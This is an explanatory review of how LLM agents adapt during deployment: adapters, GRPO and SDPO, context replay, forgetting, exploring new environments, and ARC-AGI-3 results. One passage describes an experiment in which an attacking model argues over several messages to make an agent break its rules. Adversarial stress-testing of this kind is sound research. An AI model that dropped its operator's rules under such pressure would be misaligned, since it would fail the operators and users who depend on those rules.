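In offline retraining, a developer collects data from many users, trains a new version, tests it and releases it to everyone. An adapter can learn from one agent's attempts in one deployment, and it can change between tasks or even during one. Other customers still get the original model. An operator can restore the original behaviour by removing the adapter, but can't delete a single lesson from it, such as the furniture shop's "L-" prefix.

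*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an adapter while the agent works. One graphics processor handles the agent's requests while another trains the adapter. Each finished attempt goes into a buffer with its reward. The training program repeatedly draws a few attempts from the buffer to update the adapter, and the server loads the new version without stopping. To use the system, a developer changes one line of the agent's code to send its requests to this server.

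### GRPO: comparing several attempts

Reinforcement learning makes actions more probable if they led to high rewards. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular version for language models, a reward counts as high if it is above the average for several attempts at the same task.

Suppose the furniture shop has a test copy of its order system, where the agent can try the same refund four times with the same weights and context. As before, a successful attempt scores the fraction of its ten calls that it didn't use, and a failed attempt scores zero.

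| Attempt | What happened | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Used the prefix early, refund on the third call | 0.7 | +0.45 |
| 2 | Never found the order | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | Found the prefix late, refund on the seventh call | 0.3 | +0.05 |
| 4 | Refunded the wrong order | 0 | −0.25 |

The mean reward is 0.25. The advantage A of an attempt is its reward minus this mean, and it applies to every token the agent wrote in that attempt. (Some versions also divide by the standard deviation.) Training then adjusts the adapter to increase the average, over all these tokens, of

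min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) · A)

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. The limits here are the ones that Mirtaheri and colleagues used.

Suppose the agent wrote "L-" in the first attempt with a probability of 0.10. Raising that to 0.12 makes ρ equal to 1.2 and increases the token's contribution from 0.45 to 0.54. Once the probability passes 0.128, the contribution stays at 0.576, so raising it further gains nothing. In the second attempt the advantage is negative, so training lowers the probabilities of its tokens, but lowering a token's probability by more than 20% gains nothing further. Without these limits, several training steps on the same four attempts could change the model too much based on very little evidence.

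GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit. If the agent made a pointless call in the first attempt, that call becomes more probable too, and only further attempts can correct this. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing. GRPO also needs several attempts at the same task, which the shop can arrange in a test system but not with a real customer. Fallah and colleagues therefore left GRPO out of their system and used methods that learn from single attempts.

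### Self-distillation: the model as its own teacher

GRPO learns only from the reward and ignores error messages such as "order not found". Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use such messages to train the weights. Their method, SDPO, has four steps:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. The environment returns feedback, such as an error message. If another attempt at the same task succeeded, that attempt can serve as feedback too.
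3. The same model reads the task again with the feedback in its context. It doesn't write a new answer, but calculates how probable each token of the original attempt now looks.
4. Training moves the model towards these revised probabilities when it has no feedback to read.

The model with the feedback is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. The advantage of a token is

log( probability with feedback / probability without feedback )

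Suppose that, at the point where the shop's agent typed the order number, the student gave "L-" a probability of 5% and the teacher gives it 60%. The advantage of "L-" is log 12, or about 2.5. The student gave the bare number 90% and the teacher gives it 30%, so its advantage is about −1.1. Both models would start the lookup the same way, so those tokens get an advantage of about zero. SDPO can therefore locate the step at fault and raise the probability of a token that the agent never wrote.

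This works only if the model can interpret the feedback. After SDPO training on competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B solved 48.8%, compared with 41.2% after GRPO and 27.9% before training. But with the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. The teacher also has to change more slowly than the student. When Hübotter and colleagues let both change together, the best accuracy was 36.1%, and training eventually broke down.

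SDPO was also used on single problems that the model almost never solved in 64 tries. Within 2,750 attempts, it found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for an agent that kept past feedback in its context. That agent's context filled up after about 1,000 attempts, so it had to drop the oldest feedback. Few deployed agents could try a task thousands of times, but the experiment shows how weights can absorb more experience than a context can hold.

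### Context and weights on the same tasks

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared GRPO, SDPO and in-context learning on the same sequences of tasks. Their agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, and worked on 109 tasks in four environments. It repaired bugs in one Python library, managed files in AppWorld, took measurements in a simulated laboratory, and corrected faulty queries to one financial database. The agent went through each environment's tasks in five different orders, under the score-then-update rule. Its score on a task was its success rate over 16 simultaneous attempts, after which it made at least 16 more attempts to gain experience.

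For in-context learning, the agent replayed complete past attempts in its context, without summaries, up to a limit of about 76,000 tokens. The researchers chose this simple method partly because raw histories had outperformed dedicated memory systems on *Continual Learning Bench*. The best of four replay policies kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding new ones when it reached the limit. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

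| Method | Python library (22 tasks) | AppWorld (21) | Laboratory (22) | Database (44) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no memory | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Best replay policy | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| The same, plus SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| The same, plus GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

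Replay alone raised the mean by more than 20 points and GRPO alone by about eight. Using both was best on average, but GRPO added only 2.2 points to the best replay policy, a small gain given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3, and it lowered the score on AppWorld. The stronger evidence for combining them is that GRPO raised the mean under all four replay policies. The largest gain was 6.3 points, under a policy that also replayed failures, and there GRPO helped in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. GRPO also added 6.4 and 4.3 points to the best replay policy in two further environments with 32 and 64 tasks, though the researchers ran these in only one order.

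SDPO lowered the mean when used alone and with two of the four replay policies. On AppWorld, the agent with SDPO scored 13 points lower than one that had learned nothing.

The researchers also tested the adapter and memory of some finished agents separately. On tasks it had already seen in the Python library, one agent succeeded 43.8% of the time with both its adapter and its memory, 32.1% with only the adapter, and 23.6% with only the memory. So the adapter had stored something useful that didn't depend on the replayed text. On AppWorld, however, agents with only the adapter did worse than the original model. These tests used one task order and tasks the agents had already practised, so the results don't show how either part would handle new tasks.

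### Experience that discourages checking

Replay made agents faster because they no longer had to rediscover how their environment worked. On AppWorld, they almost stopped looking up documentation, since the replayed attempts already showed which commands to use. On the database tasks, though, they increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first, even though an old attempt that shows how the tables are arranged can't show whether a new query is right.

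Adding GRPO brought back many of these checks while keeping the number of repeated lookups low. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to divide a $119 electricity bill among four people and request payment from the other three. In one attempt with replay alone, it asked each roommate for $31.25 and finished. With GRPO as well, it correctly calculated each share as $29.75, sent the requests and read them back before finishing. Across 16 attempts at this task, adding GRPO raised successes from ten to 16, and the number of attempts in which the agent inspected its finished work from one to seven. Nine of the 16 successes came without an inspection, so the extra checking can't explain the whole improvement.

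Checking doesn't always help, either. On one database task, the agent with replay and GRPO ran test queries in all 16 attempts and succeeded in two, while the agent with replay and SDPO ran none and succeeded in six. The correct query had to break ties between records with the same timestamp. In the attempt the researchers describe, the GRPO agent ran its query without noticing the ties.

Mirtaheri and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference between the training methods. GRPO reinforces whole attempts that score well, including any checks they contain. SDPO's teacher is given a successful attempt or the feedback, so it has less need to explore, and the student may learn to act as if it had that information too. They did not test this directly, for example by forcing or preventing checks.

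It is unclear how far the results extend beyond one small model and sequences of 21 to 44 tasks. Short sequences favour replaying attempts in the context over updating weights, because a replayed attempt has its full effect on the next task while weights change in small steps. A longer sequence would also leave more experience outside the context. On the database tasks, the longest of the four main sequences, GRPO alone did about as well as the best replay policy, though these tasks also differed from the others in other ways. But the experiment favours GRPO by allowing 32 attempts at each task with a reliable grader, which few real deployments can offer. SDPO got 48 attempts per task but only three training steps, against GRPO's eight, so the experiment doesn't compare the two with equal amounts of sampling and training.

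### When weight updates do better

Fallah and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about context and weights. Their agent, which ran on Qwen3-8B, had to follow complex rules in its instructions while another model, playing the user, tried over several messages to make it break them. The attacking model adjusted its approach as the agent improved. The agent went through each of 100 such scenarios once, in five batches of 20.

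The first results column in the table gives the success rate on batches the agent had not yet reached. Forgetting is the average drop from the agent's best score on an earlier batch to its final score on that batch. PPO and REINFORCE++ are reinforcement-learning methods that can learn from single attempts.

| Method | Later batches | Forgetting | All scenarios, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2 |
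| Past examples in the context | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

The final scores include scenarios the agent had trained on, so the scores on later batches are the fairer test. On those batches, SDPO still did more than twice as well as in-context learning, which was barely better than no adaptation.

The disagreement is probably due largely to differences in what the agents had to learn. An agent that works with one code library or one set of apps benefits from facts and procedures, which it can copy from a past attempt. The agent under attack already had the rules in its instructions but had to keep following them while a user argued against them. The experiments on user corrections suggest that adding more text is a poor way to make an agent follow instructions it already has. All 100 scenarios also required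 the same habit, so each update could help with every later scenario, whereas two bugs in a library may have little in common.

The methods differed as well. The best replay policy kept only successes and could store many of them. In the experiment by Fallah and colleagues, using past examples left the agent slightly worse at the end than no adaptation, so a better choice of examples might have narrowed the gap. Their version of SDPO could reuse an attempt over as many as 50 updates. Neither group tested its methods on the other's kind of task, so it is hard to know how much each difference matters.

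Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, 2026) also favour training the weights, at least when an agent moves between unrelated subjects. They adapted Qwen3-8B to tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA, a method that has a language model rewrite the prompt and keeps the best versions, gained almost 40 points on the financial questions but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. The ACE playbook's scores rose and fell similarly. The only method they tested that finished at or above its starting level on all three subjects was a form of self-distillation that trains the weights on example answers while keeping the model close to its previous version.

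This is good evidence against using one evolving prompt for everything, but a memory store that retrieves notes by subject might have avoided the problem. The agents also learned from prepared training data, which a deployed agent rarely has. In a separate test, where an agent's earlier actions changed the app it was using, a playbook and fine-tuning each did better than no adaptation.

Adapting both the prompt and the weights may work better than adapting only one. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) adapted both over a sequence of three tasks and reached mean accuracies of 49.0% to 51.4%, depending on how many prompts they kept. Every version that used reinforcement learning on the weights alone scored lower, including one that rehearsed old tasks and one that penalised movement away from the original model.

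### Training in the middle of a task

The adapters discussed so far last from one task to the next. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead train an adapter during a single long task and discard it at the end. They want to stop agents from repeating themselves late in a long task, when agents often search the same places again or retry failed actions, even on tasks they sometimes solve.

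Every five steps, the method trains the adapter to predict a recent piece of text, without using a reward. The text can be the agent's latest reasoning and action, the latest observation, or a summary of progress so far. While the agent is making progress, this training reinforces new information about the task. But when the agent is stuck, it keeps producing the same text, and training on that text makes it more likely to repeat its failed actions and generate more of the same text.

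Wang and colleagues therefore give repeated text less influence. Each token's weight in the training loss is

w = max(0.05, 1 / (1 + f))

where f is the number of times that a three-token phrase containing it has appeared in earlier training text. If several phrases contain the token, the highest count applies. A new token has a weight of 1, and one from a phrase that has appeared three times has a weight of 1/4. If an agent opens a fourth drawer and finds a pencil, the familiar words about opening drawers count for little, but "pencil" counts in full.

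On 140 household tasks in ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 50.7% of the time without training, 53.1% with plain training on its own reasoning and actions, and 55.7% with the reweighting. On a set of software repairs, the larger Qwen3.5-27B improved from 57.8% to 62.7%. The 27B model gained little on the household tasks, where it seldom got stuck, and the much weaker Qwen3.5-4B stayed below 6% with every method. The training seems to help agents that can do a task but get stuck along the way. The best text to train on differed between models, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which to use.

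Updating the weights also worked better than adding to the context in this experiment. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 54.3% of the time when it was trained on the progress summaries, compared with 49.3% when the summaries were placed in its context. The context already contained the whole history of the task, so the model may have overlooked the added summaries. The adapter is discarded after each task, so the experiment tests persistence within a task but not learning from one task to the next.

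The household tasks took 28.3 minutes with training, 1.9 times as long as the 14.6 minutes without it. Sixteen tasks ran at once, each with its own adapter. The training ran on separate processors, so the hardware cost rises by more than the running time.

### Practising before an answer

Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, train an adapter for a single request. The model first estimates how likely each available action is to be right. If the top two estimates are too close, it generates one similar request with an answer, trains an adapter on this example, handles the real request and discards the adapter. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy on four tests of tool use rose from 54.7% to 60.1%.

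On one of these tests, the method reached 72.4%, while conventional training on about 13,000 examples reached 70.2%. Acikgoz and colleagues note that their method used 68 times fewer examples. But it had to train a separate adapter for each of 190 of the 294 requests, whereas conventional training is done once. Putting the invented example in the context instead took less computation and reached 68.4%, about two points above the untrained model.

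A model can improve by training on an example it wrote itself. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that this training sharpens the model's preferences, so that it uses its existing knowledge more consistently. They accept that it can't supply missing knowledge. For example, practising on invented refunds wouldn't teach the furniture shop's agent about the prefix "L-".

*TIMA* (Sui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also trains on the agent's own output but keeps the updated weights. It leaves the main model frozen and adds a smaller one, which produces eight vectors that the main model receives along with its usual input. After each turn, training adjusts the small model to make the action the agent just took more probable. The system keeps a bank of these small models and picks one for each new task by similarity. It outperformed A-Mem, a memory system that stores text, by up to 26.3% on ALFWorld.

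This training does not depend on whether the action was correct. The system ignores turns on which the main model was very uncertain, but training still makes confident mistakes more probable. Tent had the same weakness with images. The bank also started with small models already trained on 300 successful attempts per benchmark, so part of the advantage may come from that earlier training.

### Is the extra computation worthwhile?

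Most of these experiments report accuracy but don't test whether a simpler use of the same time, such as longer reasoning, would work better. *Navigating the Cost-Performance Pareto Frontier of Test-Time LLM Agent Adaptation* (ICLR 2026) compares changes to the context, external memory and weights by the time each takes to adapt. Adaptation helped most when a task required better reasoning with knowledge the model already had, and only a little when the model had to learn new facts.

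This fits the experiments on practice examples and on training during a task, neither of which taught the model to do much that it couldn't already do. It is harder to reconcile with the results from the replay agents, which benefited from what they had learned about their apps and databases. A worked procedure may be easier to reuse than an isolated fact, or the tasks may have differed in how often the same fact came up again.

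### Forgetting

To measure how much later training damages earlier abilities, Harrington and colleagues test the model on every subject after every stage. If R_{i,k} is its score on subject k after stage i, and there are K stages, the average change on earlier subjects is

1/(K−1) · Σ (R_{K,k} − R_{k,k})

with the sum running over all subjects except the last. If the shop's agent scored 70% on refunds right after training on them and 55% after later training on deliveries, refunds would contribute −15 points. A negative average means the model has forgotten.

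Training an agent on its own attempts seems to limit the damage to its other abilities. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming and then tested it on other abilities, where its average score was 43.5% before training, 42.4% after SDPO and 41.8% after GRPO. When they instead trained it to imitate successful answers written by the teacher, the average fell to 41.4%, and the model solved 42.7% of the programming problems, compared with 48.8% after SDPO. A likely reason is that an agent's own attempts are close to what it would already write, so training on them changes the model less than training on text it would not have written. But individual abilities can decline more than the average. Even with SDPO, the creative writing score fell from 13.7% to 11.1%.

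A model can forget even when its weights are frozen. In the experiment by Fallah and colleagues, in-context learning led to about twice as much forgetting as SDPO, presumably because the examples in the context changed.

Reusing old attempts makes training more efficient, but it can destabilise the model, because the attempts come from an earlier version of the weights and become less suitable as the model changes. With REINFORCE++, Fallah and colleagues found that performance improved as they kept attempts for longer, up to 25 updates, but collapsed when they kept them for 50. An operator updating a deployed agent this way would need to detect such a collapse before customers noticed it.

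### Testing a model that keeps changing

Nobody can read an adapter as they would a note, so the only way to find out what an update changed is to test the agent's behaviour. In the GRPO runs by Mirtaheri and colleagues, the weights changed eight times per task, or 352 times over the 44 database tasks. If every customer has a private adapter, the adapters also diverge, and testing one reveals little about the others.

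Running every safety test after every update would be impractical. A more realistic plan would be to test at fixed intervals, save a copy of each adapter that passes and restore the last good copy when a later version fails. Adapters are small enough to save repeatedly. But the agent would work with untested weights between tests, and restoring an old copy would erase anything useful it had learned since. The tests would also need to cover abilities the agent rarely uses in its job, because damage to them wouldn't show up in its daily results. Mirtaheri and colleagues measured improvement within each environment and did not check whether their agents had kept their general abilities.

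Adapters have to be retrained when the base model changes, because an adapter fits only the weights it was trained with. Notes written by one model can often help another, as some of the memory experiments showed. Acikgoz and colleagues mention the rapid release of better models as a reason to avoid large training runs, which developers have to repeat for each new model. An operator with hundreds of private adapters would have to repeat a smaller training run for each one, and would need to keep the original attempts to train the replacements.

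## Learning how an unfamiliar environment works

An agent can learn from corrections, verdicts and past attempts only after it has started its tasks. In a new website, tool set or game, it also has to learn how the environment works. It can often do this without a judge, because it can see what each action does.

In *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish between not knowing an environment's formats and not knowing what actions do there. For example, an agent booking a flight on an unfamiliar travel site may try to click "Search" when the button is labelled "Go". Or it might click "Go" expecting a list of flights, and a calendar opens instead. Labels are usually visible on the page, but the agent discovers the calendar only by clicking. Chen and colleagues therefore use a different method for each problem.

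### Learning the labels

For formats, they add a single vector δ to the frozen model's last internal state h, just before the model turns that state into a score, or logit, for every possible token:

logits = (h + δ)Wᵀ

W is a fixed matrix with one row per token. In Qwen2.5-14B, δ has 5,120 numbers. It starts at zero, and before each action the system takes one small training step,

δ ← δ − η∇L

where L is the model's error in predicting each token of its own context from the tokens before it, ∇L is the direction in which δ would increase that error fastest, and η is the step size. The step uses no reward and no correct answer. If "Go" appears in the context more often than the model expected, its score goes up.

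Suppose the model is initially three times as likely to choose "Search" as "Go". If the training step raises the logit of "Go" by 1 and lowers that of "Search" by 1, the odds shift toward "Go" by a factor of e², about 7.4, which makes "Go" about 2.5 times as likely as "Search".

The formula expands to hWᵀ + δWᵀ, so at any given step the vector δ adds the same amount to a token's score wherever the token might appear. It can make "Go" more likely in general, but it can't teach the model to click "Go" only after choosing a date. The system also resets δ for each new task, so the agent doesn't keep these adjustments from one task to the next. One update adds about 3% to the response time.

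### Exploring before the first task

To learn what actions do, the agent explores the site before any user gives it a task.

1. A language model reads a short description of the site and invents ten "personas", such as a first-time user who wonders what happens if you search for flights without choosing a date.
2. For each persona, an agent explores the site for up to 30 steps, with instructions to try actions it hasn't tried. After each step, a model compares the page before and after and writes a rule, such as "Clicking 'Go' on the main page opens a calendar."
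3. A second model deletes trivial and repeated rules but keeps surprises, including clicks that should have done something and didn't. On the shopping site, this cut 334 rules to 52.
4. The agent reads the remaining rules whenever it works on a real task.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. BFCLv3 tests sequences of calls to software tools, such as a file system or a car's controls. The vector requires access to a model's internals, so only the open Qwen model could use it. Chen and colleagues did not explore τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test, because they saw no fixed rules to discover there.

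| Test and model | No adaptation | Vector | Exploration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, GPT-4.1 | 30.0 | – | 35.0 | – |
| WebArena, GPT-4o mini | 12.0 | – | 18.0 | – |
| WebArena, Qwen2.5-14B | 17.0 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| BFCLv3, GPT-4.1 | 55.5 | – | 64.0 | – |
| BFCLv3, Qwen2.5-14B | 18.5 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 21.0 |
| τ-bench airline, Qwen2.5-14B | 21.6 | 25.2 | – | – |
| τ-bench retail, Qwen2.5-14B | 43.3 | 44.9 | – | – |

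The vector raised scores by one to four points, and exploration raised them by three to eight and a half. On WebArena tasks that involve several sites at once, GPT-4.1 rose from 2% to 23% after exploring, though there are only 48 such tasks, so it went from solving about one to solving eleven. On three of the five single sites, GPT-4.1 scored three or four points lower after exploring. Chen and colleagues suggest that these sites already work as a model would predict, so the rules mostly make the context longer.

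GPT-4.1's reported average on WebArena also looks too high. Weighting its result on each site by the number of tasks there gives about 34% without exploration and 35% with it, so the gain nearly disappears. The same calculation for GPT-4o mini reproduces the reported 12% and 18%, and that model improved on all five single sites. Its results are therefore better evidence that exploration helps, although it gained nothing on the multi-site tasks. It did just as well (19%) when it explored the sites itself instead of relying on GPT-4.1's exploration. An older method, which trains a separate model to predict the next page, reached 13.5%.

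### Rewriting the agent between games

*EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent learn by playing the same text adventure several times. The game describes a place in words, the player types commands, and some commands earn points. Many essential commands earn nothing, and a single mistake can make the game impossible to win. The benchmark uses six games from the Jericho collection. Every playthrough of a game starts from the same state and allows up to 110 commands.

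One agent, the Actor, plays the whole game with fixed instructions. A second, the Evolver, then reads the transcript and can change four things:

- the prompt, for example by adding a rule against walking in circles
- the memory, which lists commands that raised the score in a given situation and patterns that led nowhere
- settings such as the temperature, which controls how varied the model's choices are
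- the tool routines, which determine when the Actor consults its memory and include a short program that condenses the game so far into milestones such as "Found the map"

The Evolver proposes one or more new versions of the agent. For the next playthrough, the system chooses among these and the previous version by weighing each version's average result against how rarely it has been tried. Misra and colleagues used much the same rule for fine-tuned models. Because the previous version is always a candidate, the system can return to it if a change turns out badly.

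An agent's score is the total points it earned over all its playthroughs divided by the most it could have earned. The table gives the average score over the six games.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| All past transcripts in the context | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Retrieved parts of transcripts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Running summary | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Reflexion | 0.32 | 0.34 |
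| EvoPrompt, which rewrites only the prompt | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| EvoTest | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Raw transcripts helped very little here, although replaying raw attempts worked well in the comparison of context and weights. The best policy in that comparison replayed only successful attempts, whereas a transcript of a lost adventure game consists mostly of moves that achieved nothing.

EvoTest's lead comes largely from two games. With Gemini, it scored 0.94 on *Detective* and 0.77 on *Library*, and no other method won either game. On the other four games it scored between 0.14 and 0.35, and on two of those it beat Reflexion by only 0.02. Most of the benefit comes from rewriting the prompt. On *Detective*, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.52 when the Evolver could not do this, to 0.82 without the memory, and to 0.91 without the tool routines.

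The Evolver ran on o3, a stronger reasoning model than the one playing. EvoTest's advantage was much smaller when Qwen3-32B filled both roles. In that setup, EvoTest averaged 0.35 on three games, compared with 0.31 for the same model trained with GRPO, the method that updates weights from rewards. However, an EvoTest update took under 30 seconds, while a GRPO training step took five to ten minutes on four high-end graphics processors. Because each game restarts identically, an agent can also improve by repeating commands that worked before, without understanding much about the game.

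### Games without instructions

The benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) measures how quickly an agent learns a game it has never played. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player acts by pressing one of a few keys or sometimes by clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Later levels combine what the player had to discover in earlier ones. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered it for inclusion only if at least two of the ten finished it.

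A level's score depends on how many actions the agent needed:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took, and h is the number taken by a roughly median player among those who completed the level. If the human took 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think or run code for any length of time between moves.

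There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The public games are easier. Anyone can also study them, so only the private games can show that an agent worked out something new. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

The next table gives scores on the semi-private games. The March figures come from the foundation's paper, the July figures from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which doesn't name the set, but the foundation keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard.

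| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Provider's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In September's standard set-up, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The provider's set-up also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Neither set-up contained any advice about the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the same two changes tripled GPT-5.6's score. So by late 2026 the best models could work out nearly all of these games, and much of their remaining difficulty in the standard set-up came from lacking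 a good record of their earlier thinking. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it had made up.

When a model uses software built specially for the benchmark, part of the score may reflect what the software's designers knew. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with software from a team at Duke University. On another, it scored 0% with or without the software. The designers built such software around a few public games, and it worked on some of the others but failed completely on the rest.

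Most of the highest scores with special software are on the public games. Schema, a system by Zeng and colleagues, has a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything observed, and plan its moves inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games by itself and 95.4% with Schema. But Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to replay the games that went badly, and kept the better score, even though a game is unfamiliar only the first time it is played. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its own agent software raised Claude Opus 5's score from a baseline of 30% to 100%.

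The competition on private games is a stricter test because the systems run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model on one graphics processor. Its agents test their guesses with short series of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. The model's weights don't change in response to the test games. Recording rejected guesses is especially useful when every action counts, because it keeps the agent from testing the same wrong idea again.

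### Editing the software during a game

EvoTest changes the agent only between playthroughs, but many environments never restart. Continual Harness, a system by Karten and colleagues, edits an agent during one continuous game. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a "refiner" revises the agent's prompt, helper agents, skills and memory at regular intervals.

*Prime Agent* (2026) describes a version of this in the same general-purpose harness that often failed to show agents their own notes in the ARC puzzle experiments. The harness separately stores instructions about behaviour, facts, executable procedures and the roles of helper agents. It applies each edit between two turns and records what prompted the edit and what it should achieve. The operator can return to an earlier version, and the agent cannot rewrite its basic prompt.

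In Pokémon games, an agent that started with no special software closed most of the gap with an agent that had software handwritten by experts. With Flash-Lite, a weaker model, it stalled below 20%.

Pokémon is a doubtful test of learning, though, because models were trained on a great deal of text about it. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) points out that they already have the key information needed to finish the classic games. Its agent, running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, also played less familiar games, and its results there quickly diverged from those on the classics. At one point its long-term memory failed, and it kept trying to choose a first Pokémon when it already had one. ARC-AGI-3 avoids the problem of prior knowledge by using invented games.

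GPT-5 Nano, another weak model, also failed to improve itself, as Flash-Lite did. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* cites a coding agent that builds its own tools as it works. The agent did very well with Gemini 3 Pro, but with GPT-5 Nano, trying to improve itself cut its performance by 68%. GPT-4o mini, however, wrote useful rules about websites. Describing how a page changed after a click is much easier than writing a working tool, so how capable a model must be probably depends on what it has to write.

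### Testing guesses about physical objects

A robot faces the same problem with things whose behaviour it can't see. A model can recognise a football from a camera image but can't tell how far it will roll on a particular surface. *PhysMem* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen vision-language model, which reads images and text, to plan a robot arm's actions, and separate control software carries them out. The control software never changes, so any improvement comes from better plans.

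In one task, the arm has six pushes to get a football past obstacles to a target. The model chooses the direction, contact point and speed of each push, and the system learns as follows:

1. It records each action and its result, whether good or bad.
2. It compares the result with the principles that guided the action. If they predicted it wrongly, the system examines the case more closely.
3. It groups similar cases, and a model proposes hypotheses in three forms: avoid X when Y, prefer X when Y, or do X before Y.
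4. Further attempts test each hypothesis. The system counts only the results of the action in question, so a good push still counts in favour of a hypothesis if the task fails later for another reason.
5. A hypothesis becomes a principle once its confidence score reaches a threshold, typically 0.8, with at least three supporting cases. The system discards hypotheses that have low confidence and at least two cases against them.

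With this memory, the robot scored 14.7 on ball navigation, compared with 0.7 without it. On packing irregular parts into a small area, its score rose from −1 to 9.7. Each result comes from three runs of 10 to 20 attempts.

A simulated task shows why testing the guesses matters. The robot had to insert bricks in the right order, because a brick inserted out of order blocks the others. Li and colleagues ran 100 attempts at each difficulty level.

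| Memory | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 28% |
| Similar past attempts, unprocessed | 23% | 8% |
| Free-form reflections | 61% | 31% |
| PhysMem without testing its hypotheses | 64% | 27% |
| PhysMem | 76% | 39% |

Unprocessed memories more than halved the success rate, because an arrangement that looks like a past one may need a different order. Untested rules helped on medium tasks, but only tested rules helped on hard ones. The gain also varied by model. On medium tasks it was 23 points for Gemini 3 Flash and five for Gemini ER 1.5, the weakest case. Li and colleagues conclude that the system brings out knowledge the model already has instead of teaching it new physics.

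Principles learned with one football were of little use with other balls. On their own, they led to success in one trial out of ten, the same as starting with no memory. Learning from scratch led to two successes, and combining old principles with new learning led to four. These are too few trials to rank the methods reliably, but a principle about how far a ball rolls can clearly fail when the ball changes. In stone stacking, by contrast, the old principles alone worked eight times out of ten.

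### When exploring can't be undone

Exploration uses up tokens even when nothing goes wrong. The method of Chen and colleagues uses about seven million per website. Spread over the 180 GitLab tasks in WebArena, that is nearly 39,000 tokens per task, and GPT-4.1 did worse on those tasks afterwards. On a busy site, exploration would use far fewer tokens per task because there would be many more tasks, as long as the site didn't change in the meantime.

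The risk of damage can matter much more than the tokens. Exploring is worthwhile if

n · Δ · v > C + q · D

where n is the number of later tasks, Δ is the rise in the success rate, v is the value of one more success, C is the cost of exploring, q is the chance of an irreversible accident and D is the damage it would do. Suppose the furniture shop expects 1,000 cases, exploration would raise success by five points, and each extra success is worth $2. The benefit is $100. If exploring costs $20, then a 1% chance of a $10,000 mistake is enough to make it a bad idea. The difficulty is that q and D depend on what the actions do, which is exactly what the agent doesn't know yet.

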